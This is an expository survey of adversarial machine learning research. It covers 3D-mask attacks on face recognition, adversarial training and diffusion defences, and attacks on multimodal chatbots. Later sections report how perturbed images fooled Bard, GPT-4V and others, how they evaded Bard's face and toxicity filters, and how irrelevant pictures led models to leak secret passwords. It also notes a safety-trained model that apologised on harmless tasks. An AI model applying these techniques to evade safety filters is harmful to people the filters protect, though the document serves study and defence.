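Unlike many Android phones, the iPhone 11 uses Face ID, which measures the shape of the face as well as its appearance. A printed pattern can change the colours that an ordinary camera records, but not how far each point is from the sensor, so glasses with a printed nose bridge or eyelids still have the shape of glasses. Infrared cameras cause a similar difficulty, because ink that looks like skin in visible light may not in infrared.

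Depth sensing is therefore the most likely reason why the iPhone resisted, but a single phone can't prove it, because the iPhone also has different recognition software and liveness checks. In 2019, 9to5Mac reported that Tencent researchers had bypassed one of those checks, Face ID's test of whether the user is paying attention, by exploiting its lack of 3D measurements around the eyes of someone wearing glasses. That attack did not involve making one person pass as another.

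A 3D-printed mask does change the shape that the sensor measures. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, designed partial masks with an adversarial shape and colouring. The authors came from Tsinghua, Peking University and RealAI, and joint programmes with the phone makers Oppo and Huawei helped to pay for the work. Adjusting thousands of surface points separately again led to overfitting, so the researchers used a standard statistical model of faces:

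$$S = \bar{S} + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta, \qquad T = \bar{T} + B_{tex}\,\tau$$

Here S̄ and T̄ are the shape and colouring of an average face, and the matrices B hold the main ways faces differ. The attack adjusts only the 224 numbers in α, β and τ, so the mask always looks like a face. The idea is the same as in the work on glasses, but with a 3D face model instead of the image generator.

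In digital tests with ArcFace as the source model, a mask over the eyes and nose passed as the target on one commercial service 87.0% of the time. A mask with separately adjusted points passed 75.0% of the time, and the better of two flat patches passed 36.3% of the time. The perturbations in the flat and 3D attacks were limited in different ways, so the third dimension may not explain the whole difference.

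The researchers then printed masks for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. The masks raised the average similarity score on three commercial recognition services from about 24 or less to between 75 and 84. Four commercial anti-spoofing services received photographs of the attackers, and each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50.

Complete devices were harder to fool. Yang and colleagues tested two phones and two access control systems, all with several sensors, and withheld their names. The masks got past one device for 23 of 50 pairs, and past the other three for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs. These success rates are lower than RealAI's 19 out of 19, but the results are more useful because they include failures and cover many pairs of people. They also show that extra sensors are not a complete defence, although the attacker now needs a custom 3D print that fits their own face and still fails about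 half the time.

### Phones in 2026, and attacks that skip the camera

A much simpler attack, using a printed photograph, still works on many phones. According to the OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), the British consumer group Which? could unlock 64% of the Android phones it had tested since 2022 this way. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* gives an earlier count of 19 out of 48 phones, but the two figures have different bases and don't show that phones have become worse. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* lists iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models as exceptions.

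A thief doesn't need adversarial machine learning to unlock one of the weaker phones. How much it would help against the stronger ones is uncertain. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the real threat from different attacks is hard to assess despite the many published methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who proposed an attack of their own, say that physical attacks often need conspicuous patterns, are sensitive to their surroundings or rarely succeed in practice.

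Banks and government services face a different threat when they verify customers remotely. The customer's phone records their face and sends the images to a server, and the check relies on those images coming from a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a prepared video, so printing, lighting and viewing angle no longer matter. A deepfake, a realistic synthetic video of the target, can also show the target blinking or turning their head when prompted, so it may pass liveness checks that would stop a photograph.

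Injection makes the early digital attacks more relevant than they seemed in 2019, because the attacker once again controls every pixel. It also makes depth sensors less useful, unless the server can confirm that the measurements came from genuine hardware. The software on the phone is often a weak point. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2023) reported that its researchers had found security flaws in 11 of 18 software kits for mobile face recognition, though not all of these flaws necessarily allow injection. If the phone can't be trusted, the server has to detect synthetic faces from the video itself, and RealAI went on to sell deepfake detectors for that purpose.

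## 2020–2026: adversarial training and diffusion models as defences

In 2020 the Tsinghua group was trying to improve adversarial training, the method that had held up best, while outsiders were breaking three of the group's other defences. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers that used no outside photographs, the best robust accuracy at a budget of 8 rose from about 57% in 2020 to 70.69% in 2023, mainly because researchers began training on images generated by diffusion models. The Tsinghua group refined the training method and later built a classifier out of a diffusion model, but the 2023 record came from Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab, an industrial laboratory in Singapore.

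### What adversarial training costs

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard min-max form, in which an inner step finds the worst altered image and an outer step adjusts the weights. If θ_t stands for the weights after t updates and η for the learning rate, one round of training is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x', y; \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(x^*, y; \theta_t)$$

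The inner search usually uses PGD. The developer has to repeat both steps for every batch, because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, an update takes eleven such passes instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Faster versions leave the network somewhat less robust. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested two of them on the same network in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Under AutoAttack, the network was 44.1% accurate when trained with a single attack step and 45.7% when trained with a version that reuses gradients, compared with 52.2% for the full method.

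Adversarial training also overfits badly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice and colleagues (2020) trained a network at a budget of 8 and tracked its error rate on test images altered with PGD. The error reached 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on altered training images kept falling. Ordinary image classifiers rarely have this problem. The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on a separate set of altered images is highest.

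The third drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that it is in a simple artificial setting. Suppose an animal's outline identifies it in 90% of photographs, while thousands of faint textures together identify it in 99%. An ordinary classifier will rely on the textures. If an attacker can reverse all of them within the perturbation budget, a robust classifier has to rely on the outline, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

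In reply, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images of different classes in real datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, provided its output changes slowly around each image. They blamed the loss of accuracy on current training methods. Their result is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns an artificial dataset. But proving that a good classifier exists is much easier than training one on 50,000 images.

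### Why weight decay can outweigh a new method

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to adversarial training. Benchmarks then showed that the standard method with early stopping matched almost all of them. Pang and his co-authors, all at Tsinghua, suspected that the comparisons were unfair and compiled the settings used in 21 published methods.

One of the settings that varied was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Four of the papers used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. One of Pang's own papers was among the four. The group then trained the same network with each value and got these accuracies, in per cent:

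| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Changing the weight decay alone moved robust accuracy by 7 points under PGD and nearly 6 under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so a developer who tuned weight decay on those images would not notice the effect on robustness. If a new method beats an old one by three points and the two papers used different weight decay, that difference may account for the entire gain.

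A low weight decay makes the network learn faster but overfit sooner. This only partly explains the result, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. They also plotted the boundaries between right and wrong answers and found that the higher weight decay moved these boundaries further from the images.

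The Tsinghua group retrained TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the other settings, enough to overtake the best models then on AutoAttack's leaderboard. Weakening the training attack early on raised accuracy on unaltered images by about four points and seemed to barely reduce accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack showed a loss of about two points. All of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and the group warned that the best settings may differ on other datasets.

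### Hypersphere embedding

The group's own new method from the same year is a good test of how much such methods add. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, changed the last layer of the network, which compares an image's features z with a weight vector W_l for each class l. The score for a class is

$$W_l^\top z = \|W_l\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_l$$

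where θ_l is the angle between the two vectors. The length of z multiplies every score equally, so it can't change which class wins. It does change the loss, however, so an attack that follows the gradient wastes part of its effort on it. Training has a similar problem, because the network can reduce the loss on easy images by making z longer instead of learning the hard ones.

Hypersphere embedding scales both vectors to length 1, which leaves only the angle, as in face matching. During training it also subtracts a margin m from the score of the correct class y, so that the network has to separate the classes more widely. The scores become

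$$s \, (\cos\theta_l - m \cdot \mathbf{1}[l = y])$$

with s a fixed scaling factor. The group added this to three versions of adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. The feature attack and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, are two of the stronger attacks in the paper, and the last column gives each model's lowest result under any of its attacks.

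| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Feature attack | FAB | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (PGD) | 86.75 | 53.97 | 52.38 | 51.23 | 51.23 |
| Standard with embedding | 86.19 | 59.36 | 52.88 | 54.45 | 52.88 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 56.48 | 55.09 | 53.58 | 53.58 |
| TRADES with embedding | 84.88 | 62.02 | 58.13 | 53.50 | 53.50 |
| ALP | 87.18 | 52.29 | 49.55 | 50.54 | 49.55 |
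| ALP with embedding | 89.91 | 57.69 | 48.64 | 51.86 | 48.64 |

The embedding gains more than five points each time under PGD, but in the last column it gains 1.7 points with standard training and loses 0.1 and 0.9 points with the other two. PGD probably exaggerates the benefit, as it did for the group's center loss. The embedding may still be worth using, because it adds almost no training time and made the ALP model 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images, but it improved robustness less than weight decay did.

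### Is the usual definition of robustness wrong?

Two years later, members of the group returned to the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that part of the conflict comes from how researchers define robust error. By then Pang listed both Tsinghua and Sea AI Lab as affiliations, and two of his co-authors were at each.

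Suppose people would call an animal in a photograph a wolf 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time, and that a slight change makes it 50–50. A perfect model would give 60–40 for the first picture and 50–50 for the second. The usual definition counts the second answer as an error, because it compares the model's answer for the altered image x′ with the true probabilities for the original x. Pang and his co-authors proposed to use the true probabilities for x′ instead:

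$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big), \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, p is the true probabilities, p_θ is the model's probabilities, and x′ ranges over all images within the budget. Under the new definition, called SCORE, a model that matches p everywhere has zero error, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness no longer conflict.

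Nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph, so developers can't minimise SCORE directly. The researchers replaced KL with a proper distance, which allowed them to prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error therefore helps at first. Once it falls below C, reducing it further forces the SCORE error up, which may be one cause of robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional example, the SCORE error began to rise at about the predicted point.

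In practice, the method trains with squared error instead of KL divergence. When a small network was trained with TRADES, this change and a limit on the loss together raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 83.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when training data is limited.

The weak point of the argument is the size of C, which nobody can measure on real photographs. If small changes almost never alter what a picture shows, C is close to zero and the two definitions are nearly the same. The better results would then need another explanation, such as squared error being easier to train with. The definition is more convincing as a correction to the theory than as an explanation for most of the accuracy that robust models lose.

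### Training on generated images

More training data helped much more than a better definition did. Without extra images, an adversarially trained classifier nearly memorises CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. By the end of training, its robust accuracy is nearly 60 percentage points higher on those photographs than on test images. A diffusion model can supply new labelled images. It is trained only on the same photographs, so it adds no outside information, but it can generate more variations than the classifier can memorise during training.

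Several teams had already used images from an early diffusion model called DDPM for adversarial training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, and otherwise changed little. None of the six authors gave a Tsinghua affiliation. Zekai Wang and Weiwei Liu were at Wuhan University, while Tianyu Pang, Chao Du, Min Lin and Shuicheng Yan were at Sea AI Lab, where Wang did the work as an intern.

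The team first varied the number of generated images and kept the network and the length of training fixed. The figures are accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8. The second column gives the highest accuracy the model reached during training, and the third gives its accuracy at the point in training where it did best on a separate set of altered images.

| Generated images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
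| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 86.15 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 images. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than two points, because the network was too small and the training too short to benefit from the extra images. The team therefore trained a larger network on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each. One in five images shown during training was an original photograph, so the network processed each original about 400 times but each generated image only once or twice.

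This model's accuracy was 70.69% under AutoAttack and 93.25% on unaltered images. The previous best AutoAttack result without outside photographs was 66.11%, from the same architecture trained with 100 million DDPM-generated images. In 2020, that architecture had reached 57.14% without generated images.

Image quality also mattered. A smaller classifier kept 57.8% accuracy when trained on a million poor images that EDM made in five denoising steps, and 63.4% when the images were made in 20 steps. Specifying the class of each generated image added about one point. Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of generated images for such a small dataset.

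Diffusion models can provide useful images for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that this training also improves when the classifier learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

### The dispute over DiffPure

A diffusion model can also clean an image before classification, as the group's 2017 denoiser did. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, who were not part of the Tsinghua group, called their version DiffPure. It first adds random noise n to the adversarial image x*:

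$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x^* + \sigma_t\, n$$

A larger t adds more noise and leaves less of the original picture. Enough noise makes the attacker's pattern hard to distinguish from the rest, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Too much noise would also destroy the animal in the picture. Unlike the 2017 denoiser, which learned from a fixed set of attacks, DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without any, so it can't overfit to a particular one.

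Nie and colleagues claimed 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. This was difficult to check because an attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient on every run. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode, and reports that existing automated attacks were ineffective for these reasons. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to compute the gradient of the whole process.

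Three later evaluations found much lower robustness. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, analysed the existing tests and recommended a more reliable one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, obtained the exact gradient by recomputing intermediate results to save memory, averaged it over ten random runs and took 200 fairly large steps. *ADBM* (2024) combined ideas from the earlier attacks.

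| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 44.53% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.83% |

The difference between the last two figures is too small to be meaningful, since Chen and colleagues used only 512 images and the evaluations did not all use the same version of the defence. DiffPure does protect an ordinary classifier, which would otherwise score close to zero, but less well than good adversarial training. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it is also too slow for real-time use and handles colour changes poorly. The episode resembles the breaking of the group's early defences, except that Tsinghua researchers were among those who broke this one.

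### A diffusion model as the classifier

Chen and colleagues noticed that their attacks never made DiffPure produce a picture of the wrong class. However, the cleaned image kept enough of the perturbation to fool the ordinary classifier that then labelled it. They removed that classifier and used the diffusion model to label images instead. Chen listed affiliations with the Beijing Institute of Technology and Tsinghua. The other six authors were at Tsinghua, and two of them, Dong and Zhu, also listed RealAI.

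The method adds noise to the image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, once on the assumption that the picture shows a cat, once for a dog, and so on. The correct assumption should give the best prediction. With n_θ as the predicted noise and w_t as a weight for each noise level, the error for class y and the resulting probability are

$$L_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[w_t \|n_\theta(x_t, t, y) - n\|_2^2\right], \qquad p(y|x) = \frac{e^{-L_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-L_k(x)}}$$

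The second formula follows from Bayes' theorem if all classes are equally common and the error accurately reflects how likely the image is. Running the model separately for every class would be slow, so the researchers changed its last layer to make the predictions for all classes at once.

Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier kept only 35.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also derived the best possible diffusion model, in theory, for a set of images, and a classifier built on that model kept 100%. But the set included the test images as well as the training images, so this classifier in effect compares an altered picture with the stored original and its label. The 100% result therefore does not show how well a real diffusion model could do on new pictures.

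They improved it by adjusting each image before classification, in five steps that make the image more probable under the diffusion model without changing any pixel value by more than 8. The update is almost the same as in the group's 2017 momentum attack, but it uses the accumulated normalised gradients for defence. The table compares the defence's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models trained on EDM images. The last attack in the table shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

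| Defence | Unaltered images | L-infinity, budget 8 | L2, budget 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Diffusion classifier with adjustment | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training, and the diffusion classifier's main attraction is that it is not trained on any attacks. It leads by 4.8 points in the L-infinity column, or about 24 of the 512 test images. The figures for shifted pixels should be treated with more caution, because the plain diffusion classifier scored exactly the same with and without the attack. This means the attack failed on all 479 images that the model had classified correctly, possibly because it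 was the wrong attack for this model.

The adaptive tests were more thorough than those for the group's early defences. Computing the exact gradient through all five adjustment steps would have needed too much memory, so the main test calculated the gradient as if the adjustment did nothing, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. To check this approximation, Chen and colleagues reduced the adjustment to a single step so that they could compute the exact gradient. Accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one. They also designed an attack to produce images that the adjustment would leave unchanged, but it was less effective than the main attack. The gradients were nearly identical each time they were computed, so randomness was not hiding them.

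This is good evidence, though the approximation could be worse with five steps than with one. Like any result from an attack, 75.67% is only an upper limit on the true robustness. A certified bound gives a lower limit, by proving mathematically that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Chen and colleagues say that a follow-up paper from 2024 analyses the certified robustness of their classifier. RobustBench would not admit the defence to its main ranking, because the defence runs an optimisation process during classification.

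### The best results in 2026

Models adversarially trained on generated images still lead the rankings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the 2023 model by Wang and colleagues fifth on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking and first on the 100-class CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy is only 42.67%. An even deeper network from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ranks first on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4, the best model in the group's ARES-Bench study kept 62.3% accuracy under attack in 2023.

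Most of the progress since 2020 has come from scaling up, but the gains shrink quickly when only one factor grows. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, going from 1 million to 50 million generated images added 1.2 points with the network and training length fixed. Longer training with larger batches added nearly three more points, and a deeper, wider network added another three and a half.

Robust accuracy is still far below human performance. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label about 99.4% of unaltered images correctly, and people usually see the same object after a change of 8 or less. But perfect robust accuracy may be the wrong target. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and if a small change makes one look like a different animal to people too, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake. A fair comparison has to test people on the altered images, and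 Bartoldson and colleagues included a human evaluation in their study.

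## 2023–2026: attacks on and tests of multimodal models

By 2023, chatbots had begun to accept pictures as well as text, which exposed them to the attacks researchers had developed for image classifiers. That September, the Tsinghua group altered 100 photographs so that Google's chatbot Bard misidentified the main object in 22 of them. The same pictures misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45 times and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86 times. Attacks published in 2026 still make recent chatbots misdescribe images. The group also built benchmarks for unsafe answers and videos. Its results suggest that training a model to resist altered images does little to stop it from answering harmful requests.

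### How an image reaches the language model

A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, usually consists of a language model with a vision encoder attached. The encoder f turns the image x into an embedding, much as a face recognition model does. A smaller network P then converts the embedding into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model therefore gets the user's question and

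$$P(f(x))$$

but never the pixels themselves. If the encoder produces the embedding of a dog for a picture of a panda, nothing later in the system can correct it.

An attacker can't compute gradients through a closed chatbot but can use public image encoders as a reasonable substitute. Many developers start from CLIP or a similar encoder trained on captioned images, so different encoders often respond to the same features. A perturbation that moves an image's embedding far in several public encoders will often move it in a private one too.

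*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, gives some preliminary evidence for this explanation. It reports that an attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on a relative of CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two encoders of other kinds. Against GPT-4o, perturbations computed on a single open model succeeded at most 16% of the time. Computing them on two models together raised this to 41%, and adding more models brought it to no more than 45%.

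### The Bard study

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, took 100 photographs from the dataset of the 2017 NIPS competition and kept that competition's largest budget, 16 on the 0–255 scale. Their main attack used three public encoders: CLIP, BLIP-2's encoder and an ordinary vision transformer. Within the budget, it looked for the altered image x* whose embeddings were as far as possible from those of the original:

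$$\max_{x^*} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \|f_i(x^*) - f_i(x)\|_2^2$$

To solve this, they combined the group's common-weakness attack with random changes to the image's frequency content, which make the result depend less on any one encoder.

Dong and colleagues also attacked three complete open models, pushing each towards a specific wrong sentence. They needed a target sentence because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less likely would still leave the others. This attack fooled Bard 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the attack on vision encoders. They suggest that the encoder attack transferred better because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

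An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, for example by describing a stone castle as two men. Errors in colour, number or background did not count, nor did invented details. The table shows the encoder attack's results as percentages of the 100 images.

| Chatbot | Wrong object, original images | Wrong object, altered images | Refused, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
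| Bard | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 4 | 86 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. The gap between Bard and Bing Chat is small enough to be chance, but Bing Chat refused 30 of the images because it detected the noise. It identified the main object in only 44, compared with 73 for Bard and 55 for GPT-4V. For most users a refusal is better than a false description, but someone who only wants to stop a chatbot from reading an image would count a refusal as a success.

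Using several encoders made the attack more effective, as it had in 2017. On a subset of 20 images, an attack using one encoder fooled Bard at most once, an attack using two fooled it two or three times, and the attack using all three fooled it four times. The images that fooled Bard with the request "Describe this image" also fooled it when the researchers reworded the request.

The study was early, but *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) had already reported in July that Bard failed on a handful of adversarial images. The larger study gives failure rates, but only for the versions available when Dong and colleagues tested Bard, from 10 to 15 September 2023, and GPT-4V, on 13 October. A company can change its model or filters without telling anyone, and Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so nobody can repeat the test.

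### Bard's filters

Bard refused to describe images that contained faces or that it classified as violent, bloody or pornographic. Dong and colleagues altered such images and counted an attack on the face filter as successful if Bard described the image.

With a budget of 16, 4 of 100 high-resolution portraits and 8 of 100 smaller celebrity photographs got past the face filter. Doubling the budget raised these figures to 7 and 38. The toxicity filter let through 36 of 100 images with a budget of 16.

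Dong and colleagues conclude that both filters are easy to evade, which is fair for the toxicity filter. But the face filter stopped at least 93% of the high-resolution portraits even at the larger budget. They don't report how often it misses unaltered photographs, so a few of the portraits that evaded it might have done so without being altered.

The press made more of the study than the results support. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* repeated the researchers' warning that criminals could use weaknesses in these models to produce harmful content, but noted that the paper did not explain how. Most of the study concerned misdescription, such as calling a panda a cat, which the researchers themselves regard as not very harmful. The toxicity result comes closer to a safety failure, because Bard described material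 that Google had meant it to refuse.

Dong and colleagues thought adversarial training was a poor defence for large models because of its known drawbacks. They preferred to clean images before the model processed them, possibly with a diffusion model, although some of them had helped to break DiffPure, a defence that works this way.

### MultiTrust: from wrong descriptions to unsafe answers

The following year, members of the group and researchers at Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and RealAI published a much broader test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, assessed 21 models, four of them closed, on 32 tasks with about 23,000 pairs of images and text. The tasks cover five aspects of trustworthiness:

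- Truthfulness: whether the model gets facts right, including when the user or the picture misleads it.
- Safety: whether it avoids toxic output and refuses harmful requests.
- Robustness: whether it copes with unusual images and adversarial examples.
- Fairness: whether it avoids stereotypes and biased preferences.
- Privacy: whether it recognises and protects personal information.

Zhang and colleagues used simple rules to score the tasks with fixed answers. For open answers, they used GPT-4, commercial toxicity detectors or a smaller classifier that recognises refusals. GPT-4's numerical ratings correlated at 0.91 with human ratings on a sample. This supports the scoring of only one of the 32 tasks, a set of questions about images from unusual sensors such as infrared cameras, because the other tasks don't use those ratings. For refusals, they relied on checks that other researchers had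 made for earlier benchmarks.

GPT-4V and Claude 3 did best overall. They refused an average of 69.5% of requests to describe pornographic or violent images, while most of the open models refused none. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy, but the correlation was only 0.60, and some open models that rivalled GPT-4V on general benchmarks scored far below it on trustworthiness.

Adversarial images reduced most models' accuracy at naming simple objects from over 90% to below 20%. Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, were much less affected. Both have unusually large encoders unlike those the attackers used, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker can remove this advantage by adding those encoders to the source models used to create the images. The two models' resistance was therefore probably due to the attackers' choice of source models rather than to general robustness.

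### Does a picture weaken safety in text?

MultiTrust also measured how models respond when a user attaches an irrelevant picture to a question. The pictures were random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs. In one task, the model receives private details such as passwords, with an instruction to keep them secret, and the user then asks for one of them. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each of three models refused.

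| Model | Text only | With an irrelevant picture | With a relevant picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 27.9 | 13.0 |

Even a meaningless picture made all three models reveal more, although the question and the secret were entirely in text. In other tests, irrelevant pictures sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them, and relevant ones could help a model answer factual questions.

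Training a language model to use images may also damage its existing safety training. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 are both built on Llama 2, a language model with safety training, but only mPLUG-Owl2 trains Llama 2's weights further. When the harmful request appeared as text inside an image, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of the time and mPLUG-Owl2 only 14.5%. mPLUG-Owl2 did not lack the relevant knowledge, since it scored 81.0% at recognising dangerous uses of objects, compared with 42.9% for MiniGPT-4. The two models differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would train the same model with and without changes to the language model's weights.

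### Robust encoders do not make safe models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the benchmark to 30 models and called the new version MultiTrust-X. They also applied eight existing remedies to one open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, allowing a direct comparison between the group's older specialty and safety training.

FARECLIP and SimCLIP are adversarially trained versions of CLIP that can replace a model's normal encoder. VLGuard and SPA-VL are datasets for training a model to handle harmful requests safely. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Basic ability" covers perception and reasoning, and the last column averages ten scores, including the three shown.

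| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Basic ability | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28.45 | 37.37 | 54.06 | 48.45 |
| FARECLIP encoder | 75.00 | 45.40 | 45.56 | 50.24 |
| SimCLIP encoder | 76.42 | 34.58 | 45.29 | 50.06 |
| VLGuard training | 34.44 | 97.63 | 47.95 | 67.40 |
| SPA-VL training | 29.57 | 91.82 | 48.05 | 66.03 |

The robust encoders raised adversarial robustness by more than 46 points. Resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give output it should refuse, rose by 8 points with one encoder and fell by 3 with the other. Safety training greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks but raised adversarial robustness by at most 6 points. At least in this model, the two problems are largely separate. All four remedies also reduced the model's basic ability, and the VLGuard version often began its answers with an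 apology even when the task was harmless.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They rewrote VLGuard's answers so that the model reasons about the risk before it responds, and installed the FARECLIP encoder. The result, RESA, scored 69.66 overall, compared with 66.29 for Phi-3.5-Vision, the best released open model in the study.

VLGuard training alone had already scored higher than Phi-3.5-Vision, and RESA added only 2.3 points to that score. The FARECLIP encoder may account for most of this gain, since it added 1.8 points to the original model by itself. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the reasoning helps. Models trained on reasoned answers scored 70.03 on basic perception, compared with 66.05 for models trained on direct answers, and refused almost as many jailbreaks. The researchers developed RESA after studying their own benchmark and tested it on that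 benchmark, so its lead may be smaller on other tests.

### Unsafe videos

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested models that generate video from text, using 4,400 prompts that cover 12 kinds of risk, from violence to copyright infringement. About half of the prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 and published attack methods produced the rest. The lead authors were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu listed both Tsinghua and RealAI as affiliations.

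One risk specific to video is what the researchers call temporal risk, in which each frame is harmless but the sequence is not. For example, a billboard might display an obscenity a few letters at a time. The table gives the percentage of videos that human reviewers judged unsafe.

| Model | Safety filter | All 12 risks | Pornography | Temporal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pika | On the prompt | 59.0 | 30.4 | 90.6 |
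| Gen2 | On the video | 40.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | On both | 46.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
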